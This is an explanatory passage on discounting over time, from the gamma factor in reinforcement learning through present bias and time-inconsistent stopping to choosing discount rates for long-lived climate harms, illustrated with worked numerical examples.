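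Burk and Averbeck conclude that impulsive people may have adapted to uncertain surroundings and needn't have a defect in their decision making. Their simulations show that this is possible, but the study didn't test any people. The simulated impulsive agent also earned less whenever the future was more dependable than expected. As the researchers point out, an agent with accurate expectations would do better than one whose impatience happened to offset its errors.

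### Horizons that are too short or too long to learn with

Some programs use a lower γ because training breaks down at a higher one. In one simulated task in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the learning program failed with γ above 0.99, even though the task had a fixed end. Most programs of this type keep γ at 0.99 or 0.995 for every task.

Discounting can hide the differences a program needs to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained programs to adjust a search algorithm while it looked for a hidden string of bits. Each run ended when the algorithm found the string, and a good policy finished much sooner than a bad one. If each step adds a penalty of 1, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 99.3 for a run of 500 steps and about 100 for a run of 5,000. A program trained on these totals can barely distinguish the two runs,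 even though one took ten times as long.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a conventional discount factor consistently made results worse when run lengths differed widely. Removing discounting solved the problem for DDQN, a common learning method that estimates the total reward following each action. It didn't work for PPO, which adjusts its policy directly from sampled runs, because undiscounted totals varied too much between runs. Extensive tuning made learning steadier, but PPO still didn't find a good policy.

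Another approach is to let γ depend on the state, so that a program looks far ahead only where its predictions are reliable. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a γ between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. Rewarding this network for accurate predictions can fail, because a lower γ gives less weight to the uncertain estimate of the future and so reduces the measured error even if the program has learned nothing. With one such method, the average γ fell to its minimum of 0.900 in all three test environments.

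To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained the network to match the rewards observed over several steps, using a separate reference factor that the network couldn't directly change. With one standard learning method, a simulated humanoid's score rose from 5,371 with a fixed γ to 6,908. In a navigation task with hazards, the score rose only from 27.8 to 28.3. Measured unsafe behaviour fell from 53 to 29, but it varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. The method also beat a standard version in a four-week live test of a recommendation system at the Chinese company JD Logistics. Their proofs cover only small problems in which each state has its own γ, which stays fixed during learning.

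### Information that pays off later

A short planning horizon reduces the value of information especially sharply, because the benefit of information often comes long after its cost. If the benefit begins k steps later, planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 multiplies the weight of the first benefit by (0.9/0.99)ᵏ, which is 0.39 for k = 10 and less than 0.01 for k = 50. The table shows the minimum γ at which the inspection is worth paying 5 for if it saves 0.1 per step, beginning after k steps.

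| Steps until the first saving | Lowest γ at which the inspection pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.9965 |

The delay also grows when a decision needs several pieces of evidence. Suppose a doctor can run 20 tests, one per step, at a cost of 0.1 each, and gets a benefit of 5 only after completing all of them. Without discounting, the tests cost 2 in total and are worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 1.8 and the discounted benefit is 4.1, so they are still worthwhile. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 0.88 and the discounted benefit is only 0.61, so the doctor wouldn't run the first test.

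*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tested whether giving an agent a bonus for reducing its uncertainty helps in such cases. In a task with only one way to gather information, the agent with the bonus and one that planned only for reward both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ from 0.9 to 1. In two other tasks, the two agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 the agent with the bonus had a success rate 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other. The bonus didn't help at γ = 0.9 because the agent needed several observations to resolve its uncertainty, and it discounted the value of the later ones too.

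A planner who lowers γ because data are scarce may choose not to collect the data that would let them raise it again. This couldn't happen in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, because their data came from agents acting at random. A planner who uses a low γ and gathers their own data needs a separate way to ensure exploration, such as a fixed share of random trials.

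## Discount rates that change with delay

The planners in the last section sometimes used the wrong γ, but nearly all used the same γ for every step of delay. A constant γ makes the Bellman equation and the Gittins index work, and ensures that a plan is still worth following when its later steps arrive. But people's choices often don't fit a constant γ, and someone who is unsure which γ is right shouldn't use a constant γ either.

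### Why a constant factor keeps plans

A person is time-consistent if they still prefer today's plan when its later steps arrive, provided they have learned nothing new. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, therefore compare what a person wants for the same circumstances when making the plan and when the later step arrives. Someone who plans to run tomorrow and then twists an ankle isn't inconsistent if, when making the plan, they already preferred not to run on a twisted ankle.

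Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. Suppose the weight on a payoff, D(k), depends only on its delay k. Seen from today, a payoff at step t+1 counts D(t+1)/D(t) times as much as one at step t. Seen from a later step s, it counts D(t+1−s)/D(t−s) times as much. The person keeps every plan only if these two ratios are always equal, so the ratio must be the same at every delay. If that ratio is γ, then D(k) = γᵏ.

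Other weights lead people to reverse their plans. Suppose D(k) = 1/(1+k), with k in years. From today, 100 in five years is worth 16.7 and 150 in six years is worth 21.4, so the person plans to wait for the 150. Five years later, the 100 is worth 100 and the 150, still a year away, is worth 75, so they take the 100.

Strotz's result concerns weights that depend on delay, but weights can also depend on the calendar date, as when someone cares more about champagne on their birthday. That extra weight doesn't change as the day approaches, so it gives them no reason to change their plans. Under Quah and Strulovici's general condition, a person keeps their plans if they give date t the weight α(t) today and α(t)/α(s) at a later date s, whatever the pattern of α. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, distinguishes this case from one in which a person's preferences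 look the same from every date. There, plans hold only if preferences are stationary, the condition from which Koopmans derived geometric weights.

### An unknown constant rate

Suppose the true discount rate is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. A payoff of 1 received in 100 years is worth 0.368 today at the lower rate and 0.0009 at the higher rate, so its expected value today is 0.184. A constant rate of 4%, the average of the two, would give only 0.018.

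| Year | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this weight | Rate for one more year of delay | Share of the weight from the 1% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.701 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.318 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |

If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, the average weight at time t is A(t) = Σ pⱼe^(−rⱼt), and the rate for a little more delay is

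R(t) = Σ pⱼrⱼe^(−rⱼt) / Σ pⱼe^(−rⱼt)

The discount rate at delay t is an average of the possible rates, with each rate rⱼ weighted in proportion to pⱼe^(−rⱼt), where pⱼ is its probability. The weights on higher rates shrink faster as t grows, so the average falls towards the lowest possible rate. The speed of this fall at any t equals the variance of the rates under the weights at that t.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) applied this argument to the return on capital, which nobody can predict centuries ahead. He mainly argues that planners should average discount factors, not discount rates. Even an unlikely low rate eventually dominates the average. If the 1% rate had only a 1% chance and the 7% rate a 99% chance, the 1% case would still supply 80% of the weight at year 100. Weitzman assumes that the investment is small and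 that its payoff is unrelated to how the world turns out. The uncertainty must also persist. If interest rates drift slowly back to a known average, the result can hold for centuries but fail over millennia.

Hyperbolic discounting comes from the same formula with a continuous range of possible rates. Tannira and Bettencourt let the rate follow a gamma distribution with mean m and a shape n, where a larger n means that the possible rates lie closer to the mean. The average weight is then

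A(t) = (1 + mt/n)^(−n)

and the rate at time t is m/(1 + mt/n). With n = 1, the weight is 1/(1+mt), the hyperbola that many psychologists fit to choices. As n grows, the formula approaches e^(−mt), which is ordinary discounting. With m = 4% and n = 1, the weight at year 100 is 0.2 and the rate has fallen to 0.8%.

### When a falling rate is consistent

A falling rate doesn't lead to broken plans if it comes from uncertainty that resolves over time. Suppose the manager's factory closes at a constant but unknown rate of either 1% or 7% a year, with equal probability. If it is still open after 100 years, the manager can be 99.8% sure, by Bayes' rule, that the rate is 1%. They then discount the next year at about 1.0%, which matches the table. The biologist Peter Sozou proposed this kind of uncertain hazard in 1998 as an explanation of hyperbolic discounting.

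When the interest rate is uncertain, a person may change course later but has no reason to regret the original plan. Suppose they can have 100 in year 100 or 103 in year 101. If they must commit today, they should choose the 103, which is worth 102.0 in year-100 terms. If they can decide in year 100, they will know the rate. They will take the 103 if the rate is 1% and the 100 if it is 7%, because at 7% the 103 is worth only 96.0. Today's planner would approve of both choices. But someone who restarted the discount schedule in year 100, as if they had learned nothing, would value the 103 at 99.0 and take the 100, which would be inconsistent with their original choice.

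A group can face this problem permanently. If one member discounts at 1%, another at 7%, and they have equal say, the group's average weights are those in the table. But neither member is mistaken, so time doesn't reveal a true rate. If they still have equal say in year 100, the group starts again at 4% and reverses its plan. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) proves that impatience always declines more under the average of several discount functions than under the one where it declines least. It cites Jackson and Yariv's example of a household whose two members, Constantine and Patience, are each time-consistent but together present-biased.

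Alcalá reports a 2018 result by Millner and Heal that a group can be consistent over time without letting one member dictate, as long as it can discount the same delay differently at different dates. In the example, the group could keep using the original schedule, but by year 100 the patient member would have 99.8% of the say, which the other member might not accept.

Uncertainty about a hazard is unlikely to explain reversals over a few days. People take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, but not when both are a month away. The hyperbola 1/(1+mt) produces this reversal only if m is above 0.1 per day, which means people would have to think there is at least a 9% chance of losing the payment by tomorrow.

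### Present bias

The most common model of such choices puts one extra weight β, below one, on everything after the present:

u₀ + β(γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …)

Ericson and Laibson trace this formula to Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to model a generation that cares less about all later generations than about itself. Laibson applied it to individuals in 1997. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, the discount factor is 0.665 between now and the next step, and 0.95 between any two consecutive later steps.

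Suppose the owner of the earlier project has this bias. Starting at once is worth 60 and waiting one step for the report raises that to 80, so waiting is worthwhile if the discount factor for that step is at least 0.75. While the decision is still in the future, the factor is 0.95, so they plan to wait. When the moment comes, the factor is 0.665 and the 80 is worth only 53.2, so they act at once. They would wait only if the informed payoff were above 90.2. Present bias therefore makes people use less information, even when they see its value in advance.

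The bias leads people to delay costs. In the earlier choice between paying 100 now and 120 at the next step, the break-even factor was 0.833. Beforehand, someone with this bias plans to pay at once, because their factor of 0.95 is above break-even. When the bill arrives, the later payment has a weight of only 0.665, so it counts as 79.8, less than the 100 due now, and they postpone paying.

If the cost keeps growing by 20% a step, the outcome depends on whether people foresee their own bias. Economists call people naive if they expect to follow their current plans, and sophisticated if they foresee their later choices. A naive person always intends to pay at the next step and never does, so after ten steps they owe 619. A sophisticated person considers when they would pay if they didn't pay now. They put off the payment for at most two steps, because a two-step delay makes the cost count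 as 91, which is better than paying 100 now, but a three-step delay makes it count as 104.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2017) gives a similar example of a smoker with hyperbolic weights and a known lifespan, for whom quitting becomes harder with time. The naive smoker always plans to quit one unit of time later and never quits. After one round of reasoning about their later behaviour, the smoker quits immediately, unless they have less than about 2.5 units of time left.

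Strotz described another remedy, restricting one's later choices, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. One step before the choice between 60 and 80, waiting is worth 50.5 and acting early is worth 39.9, so the person should then pay up to 10.6 for a binding rule that makes them wait. Ericson and Laibson consider it an open question why such commitments are rare in markets and why people usually pay so little for them. They also warn that a reversal doesn't prove that preferences are inconsistent, because doubt about later payments and the effort of resisting temptation can also make people favour the present.

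### Investing under uncertainty

Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, added present bias to the problem of when to make an irreversible investment whose value changes at random. In their model, the present ends at a random moment, and the entrepreneur multiplies any payoff after that moment by an extra weight such as 0.7. A new present then begins, in which the entrepreneur has the same bias about the future that follows it. Economists treat the entrepreneur in each present as a separate decision maker, or self.

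Suppose a project costs 100 and pays its whole value at once when the entrepreneur invests. The value has no upward or downward trend, its yearly swings are about 20%, and the present lasts one year on average. Grenadier and Wang's formulas give these thresholds:

| Entrepreneur | Project value at which they invest |
|---|---|
| Consistent, discount rate of 5% | 186 |
| Same rate with present bias, naive | 143 |
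| Same rate with present bias, sophisticated | 135 |
| Consistent, discount rate of 35% | 127 |

Present bias makes entrepreneurs invest sooner because they value a later payoff less. A naive entrepreneur believes that later selves will hold out for 186, as they would like. A sophisticated one knows that later selves will accept 135, and so values waiting less. Grenadier and Wang remark that if the consistent solution is the standard, the naive entrepreneur's mistake brings them closer to it. Foresight makes people act sooner both here and in the growing-debt problem. This helps the debtor, who would otherwise pay too late, but hurts the entrepreneur, who already invests too early.

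The order changes if the investment brings a continuing income that the entrepreneur can't sell, such as rent. The entrepreneur still pays the cost in the present, but most of the income comes later and is multiplied by the extra weight of 0.7. With the figures above, a stream that is worth 100 to a consistent entrepreneur is worth 71 to a biased one. Grenadier and Wang proved that the consistent entrepreneur then invests first, the sophisticated one next and the naive one last. If the income lasts for a limited time, the two effects cancel at a certain duration, and the sophisticated entrepreneur invests at the same time as the consistent one.

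Grenadier and Wang predict that property developers who sell buildings on completion will build sooner than those who keep them and rent them out. They mention press reports that blamed developers who sell for an oversupply of offices, but they don't test the prediction.

The result for continuing income also holds only if the entrepreneur prefers investing now to leaving the cost, weighted by 0.7, to a later self. With a present of one year and a 5% discount rate, the income must be worth at least 21 times the cost. With the table's discount rate and swings, the formula meets this restriction only if the present lasts more than about 16 years on average. Such a long present is hard to reconcile with the present bias in people's choices between today and tomorrow.

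Later studies appear to disagree about whether a falling discount rate speeds up investment. Wei and Wei (2024) find in *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* that a falling rate prompts early investment when a firm is expanding its capacity. Wei (2016) finds in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications* that a group invests later when its members' discount rates vary more.

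Whether a sophisticated entrepreneur invests sooner or later than a consistent one can depend on the consistent one's discount rate. In Grenadier and Wang's model, the average weight on a payoff at time t is 0.7e^(−0.05t) + 0.3e^(−1.05t). Someone who thought the rate was 5% with probability 0.7 and 105% with probability 0.3 would use the same weights today. The sophisticated entrepreneur invests at 135, sooner than a consistent one who discounts at 5% but later than one who discounts at the average rate, 35%.

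### Stopping when later selves disagree

If two people can both stop freely, the more patient one never stops first, but this theorem assumes that each person's preferences are consistent over time. Quah and Strulovici show that it can fail without this assumption. Suppose a project brings 1 now, loses 10 at the next step, and then brings 0.1 at each of the next 101 steps. Ann always has γ = 0.5, so she takes the 1 and stops. Ben also has γ = 0.5 today, but he will have γ = 1 from the next step on, so he is at least as patient as Ann at every date. If he took the 1, his later self would accept the loss of 10 to collect 10.1 afterwards. Today, Ben values that whole sequence at about −3.95, so he stops immediately and gets nothing.

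Ben's trouble is that he will become more patient about dates he now discounts heavily. Quah and Strulovici proved that the theorem holds for sophisticated people if each later self puts relatively less weight on more distant dates than earlier selves did. Hyperbolic discounting and present bias both meet this condition. For naive people, the theorem holds even without this condition.

They also proved that, with the same discounting, a naive person never stops before a sophisticated one. People with present bias stop later the more they underestimate their later bias. These results assume that stopping brings nothing further. If stopping means moving on to another activity that the person will also manage inconsistently, the order in which they stop can change.

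Foreseeing one's bias doesn't always determine what to do. Huang and Nguyen-Huu study managers who want to sell an insurance company whose surplus moves at random but can't fall below zero. The managers multiply the value of a sale after t units of time by 1/(1+t). At the start, they plan to sell when the surplus reaches √(1+t), so their target rises as they wait. Naive managers, who don't foresee their bias, keep restarting the plan at t = 0, so they sell as soon as the surplus reaches 1.

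For sophisticated managers, selling at any fixed level up to about 0.946 is an equilibrium, meaning that no self gains by departing from the rule if later selves follow it. Selling at once, whatever the surplus, is also an equilibrium, because waiting gains nothing if the next self will sell immediately. Starting from the naive rule and reasoning about later selves leads to a level of 0.922. Managers who could choose among the equilibria would do best with 0.946.

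*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) proves that a method of working backwards produces a sophisticated rule for a general class of stopping problems with changing discount rates. However, Wei gives an example in which the equations that normally yield such a rule have no proper solution, and attributes this to the spread of discount rates.

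## Environmental costs that last for generations

A factory whose pollution lasts for centuries harms people who haven't been born and can't take part in the decision. Carbon dioxide is the main example. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) cites an estimate that 13% to 18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. Governments therefore need a discount rate for periods too long for people's own choices to reveal one.

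### Well-being and money

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save. Economists use a formula based on his work to separate the discount rate on money, r, from the discount rate on well-being, δ (delta):

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which a planner discounts well-being only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and with η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

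If consumption grows at rate g, people consume e^(gt) times as much after t years, so an extra dollar in year t adds e^(−ηgt) times as much well-being as it does now. The planner also weights that well-being by e^(−δt), so the discount factor is e^(−(δ+ηg)t). Samuelson's condition for spending over time gives the same formula, because U′ falls at rate ηg when spending grows at rate g.

The table shows what two planners would make of a harm of 1,000 in 100 years.

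| δ | η | g | Discount rate on money | Weight from δ | Weight from growth | Harm of 1,000, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.905 | 0.273 | 247 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.223 | 0.050 | 11 |

The economist Nicholas Stern used the first set of values in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. The second set is one way to get 4.5%, which is close to the rates William Nordhaus has used in his climate models. The first planner gives the harm 22 times as much weight as the second does. The difference in δ accounts for a factor of about 4 and the growth term for a factor of about 5.5, so more than half of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how rich later people will be and how much a dollar will be worth to them.

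The growth term applies only to money. If the harm is an illness that causes the same suffering whatever the victim's income, only δ matters, and the two planners value a harm of 1,000 in a century at 905 and 223 today. The growth term can also be negative. If consumption fell by 0.5% a year, the first planner's rate on money would be −0.4%, and a loss of 1,000 in a century would count as 1,492 today.

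The size of the harm and the discount rate may also be related. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler 2002) points out that damage to natural resources can reduce what capital earns. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with a harm of 500 and a rate of 4.5%, and one with a harm of 1,500 and a rate of 1.4%. The expected present value of the harm is 188. Averaging the discount factors, as Weitzman recommends, and multiplying by the average harm of 1,000 would give only 129.

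### Should later people count for less?

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. People who spend their own money early bear the consequences, but a generation that discounts the next one's well-being doesn't. On this view, when people are born is no better a reason to give them less weight than where they are born. Stern's δ, the rate at which future well-being is discounted, is 0.1% a year. It reflects the risk of human extinction, not impatience, and implies a 90.5% chance that humanity survives the next century.

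One objection to a δ near zero is that it requires too much sacrifice from people alive now. A permanent gain of 1 unit of well-being a year is worth 67 units today at a δ of 1.5%, 1,000 at 0.1%, and more than any finite sacrifice at zero. Kenneth Arrow argued that morality allows people to give some priority to themselves and those close to them. A planner who finds the sacrifice excessive could raise η instead of δ, which reduces the sacrifice required of the present generation as long as later ones will be richer. If later generations turn out poorer, a high δ still discounts their well-being, while a high η gives their losses more weight.

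Another objection is that the money could do more good elsewhere. If 247 earned 4.5% a year for a century, it would grow to about 22,200, so spending it now to prevent a harm of 1,000 looks wasteful. But this argument holds only if someone invests the money, keeps the fund intact for a century, and pays it to the people the pollution harms.

Governments have chosen quite different discount rates. In 2023 the White House budget office lowered its main rate for judging regulations to 2%, but in January 2025 an executive order directed the office to revoke that guidance and bring back the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. The 2003 version also allows an additional calculation at a lower rate for effects that span generations.

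| Guidance | Discount rate | Harm of 1,000 in 100 years, valued today |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 2% | 135 |
| United States, 2003, restored in 2025 | 3% | 50 |
| United States, 2003, restored in 2025 | 7% | 0.9 |
| British Treasury schedule of 2003 | 3.5%, falling in steps after 30 years | 49 |

The British discount rate of 3.5% comes from Ramsey's formula, with a δ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. It falls to 3% after 30 years, 2.5% after 75 years, and eventually 1%, because rates in the distant future are uncertain.

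### Two steps that can't be undone

*Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages* (Karp and Zhang, 2006) uses a climate model in which about 0.83% of the carbon in the atmosphere disappears each year. If a ton of carbon does the same damage in every year it remains, its total discounted damage is the yearly damage divided by r + 0.0083, where r is the discount rate. That equals 45 years' worth of damage at a discount rate of 1.4%, and 19 at 4.5%.

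Emitters can't take carbon back, so a planner who expects to learn more about the damage it does may want to emit less in the meantime. But cutting emissions requires equipment that has little other use, so the planner may also want to build less of it until they know more. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) studies the tension between these two motives.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe a case in which doing nothing is the irreversible step. A town's sewage feeds algae in a lake, which may lose its trout. If the town treats the sewage, it can stop when it learns that the lake was in no danger. But if it waits and the trout disappear, they may never return, because the nutrients already in the lake keep circulating after treatment starts and another fish may take the trout's place. Fisher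 and Hanemann compare the value of later information if the town acts now with its value if it doesn't, to find out whether expected learning strengthens the case for treatment.

A numerical example shows how the discount rate affects the choice. Suppose a factory's pollutant is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and research will settle the question in ten years. If it is dangerous, each decade of emissions will cause a harm of 1,000 after a century. A filter costs 200, stops the emissions permanently and can't be resold. The table shows the expected discounted cost of each plan.

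| Discount rate | Install the filter now | Wait, and install it if the pollutant is dangerous | Never install it | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 200 | 210 | 944 | Install now |
| 2% | 200 | 150 | 373 | Wait |
| 4.5% | 200 | 69 | 15 | Never install |

The planner should install the filter at once if the discount rate is below about 1.5% and should wait for the research if it is between 1.5% and about 3%. Above 3%, the planner should never install it, even if the research proves the pollutant dangerous. The research is worth about 50 at a rate of 2% and nothing at the other two rates.

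The discount rate affects this choice through two weights. The weight of the later harm is 22 times lower at 4.5% than at 1.4%, while the weight of anything the research saves ten years from now falls only from 0.87 to 0.64. The rate has most of its effect through the harm because the harm comes much later than the knowledge. At a low rate, another decade of emissions does too much harm to justify waiting. At a high rate, the planner never pays to cut emissions, like Sen's impatient polluter, but here other people bear the harm.

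The decision also depends on how long the research takes. At a 2% discount rate, waiting costs 190 if the research takes twenty years and 223 if it takes thirty, so the planner should install the filter now if it takes thirty. At 1.4%, research that took only five years would reduce the cost of waiting to about 155, and the planner should wait.

### Epstein's condition

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when this holds for decisions about amounts, such as how much to build or emit.

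In Epstein's model, the planner chooses an amount x₁, sees a signal about the state of the world, and then chooses x₂. J(x₁, p) is the highest expected payoff the planner can reach after choosing x₁ if the signal leads them to the belief p. At the best x₁, the slope of J with respect to x₁ is zero on average over the beliefs the signal might produce.

A more informative signal spreads those beliefs out without changing their mean. This lowers the average of a concave function, one whose graph bends downwards, and raises the average of a convex one. Provided that J itself is concave in x₁, there are three cases:

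- If the slope is concave in p, better information never raises x₁ and usually lowers it.
- If the slope is convex in p, better information never lowers x₁ and usually raises it.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signal.

Epstein applied this to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but can't turn it back. Suppose an extra acre of highway will be worth 6 in the next period if roads turn out to matter more, and will lose 10 if farms do, with equal chances. A planner who won't learn which matters more expects to lose 2 on an acre paved today. A planner who will learn can pave the acre later if roads matter more, so paving it today gains nothing if they do and still loses 10 if farms matter more. The expected loss rises to 5, so this planner paves less today.

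The same reasoning doesn't settle how much to save. Suppose someone will learn more about the return on their savings before deciding how much to save next year. Spending money now is irreversible and limits what they can do later, which is a reason to spend less. But better information also makes each dollar of savings more useful, so they can afford to spend more now. Epstein found that people save more if their relative risk aversion (the η of Ramsey's formula) is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it equals 1.

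### Why emissions are different

A highway built on farmland affects the next period only by limiting how much farmland is left. Mäler shows that learning reduces irreversible development whenever benefits are a sum of separate concave terms, one for each period's choice. Emissions don't fit this pattern because they add directly to later damage. As *Option Value and Flexibility* notes, Epstein's model allows for such direct effects, but his condition then has to be checked case by case.

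In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Ulph and Ulph proved that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither the concave nor the convex condition of Epstein's theorem, so the theorem can't show whether expecting to learn raises or lowers emissions. They derived a separate condition under which expecting to learn lowers emissions. In an existing climate model, however, they found that for most parameter values, a planner who expected to learn should cut emissions less today than one who did not.

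One reason is that emissions are less irreversible than they seem. Suppose a country emits 100 units a decade, then learns that the damage is worse than it thought and wants 60 fewer units in the air. It can emit 40 in the next decade instead of 100. Its earlier emissions restrict it only if it wants to cut more than 100, because emissions can't fall below zero. Karp and Zhang report that in both Kolstad's and the Ulphs' simulations, this limit mattered only under extreme assumptions, if at all.

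According to Narain and Fisher, Kolstad found in a numerical model that planners invest less in equipment if they can't convert it to other uses, but that the permanence of greenhouse gases doesn't lead them to invest more.

### How much learning changes the numbers

In Karp and Zhang's model, a regulator doesn't know how quickly damage rises with the amount of carbon in the air, and learns about it from each decade's damage, which also varies at random. This regulator should always cut emissions less today than one with the same beliefs who doesn't expect to learn. A regulator who can respond to bad news with deeper cuts suffers less from it, so an extra ton emitted now does less expected harm.

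They then fitted the model to estimates of the damage from doubling the carbon in the air from its pre-industrial level. Learning reduced the best cuts in the first decade by 16% if the expected damage was 0.3% of world output, by 19% if it was 1.33%, and by 20% if it was 3.6%. A planned cut of 10% would become a cut of about 8%. The damage estimate mattered much more, since raising it from 1.33% to 3.6% increased the best cuts by 138%.

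Karp and Zhang also varied the speed of learning by changing how random the damage was. In their main case, the variance of the regulator's estimate (on a logarithmic scale) halves after one decade and falls to a sixth of its initial value after five. If the random variation were several hundred times larger, the regulator would learn almost nothing from a decade of evidence, and expected learning would have a negligible effect on today's cuts. With smaller increases in randomness, the effect was still significant. They kept the discount rate at 3% throughout, so their results don't show how the effect of learning depends on the rate.

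A regulator who acts less at first may act more later. If the true damage is 3.6% but the regulator starts out expecting 1.33%, learning brings the expected amount of carbon very close to the best level within fifty years. A regulator who never learned would keep making cuts that were too small.

The model leaves out sudden catastrophes, and Karp and Zhang expect that including them would weaken their result and might reverse it. Narain and Fisher model a catastrophe that ends all well-being forever. If its probability doesn't depend on emissions, sunk equipment costs reduce investment in cutting emissions, and gases that can't be removed increase it. If the probability rises with the amount of gas in the air, cutting emissions also raises the chance of survival, like the safety measure that halved a business's risk of failing. This strengthens the case for acting early and weakens the case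 for delaying investment in equipment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later argued in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that Epstein's theorem covers more cases than economists had thought, including some in which early choices directly affect later benefits.

Random changes in pollution can also favour acting early. In Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, a planner can pay a one-time fixed cost to reduce emissions, and damage grows with the square or cube of the amount of pollutant. A higher discount rate makes the planner wait until more pollutant has built up. Small random changes can make the planner act either earlier or later, but large enough ones make it best to act at once, because they raise the expected damage without limit while the cost of acting stays the same.

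All these models assume that information arrives whatever the planner does. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* considers people who doubt that human emissions cause warming. Changing emissions and watching the climate's response would help settle the question, and a cut is a better test than an increase because an increase can't be undone. Doubters may therefore have a reason to cut emissions, in some cases by more than people who are already convinced.
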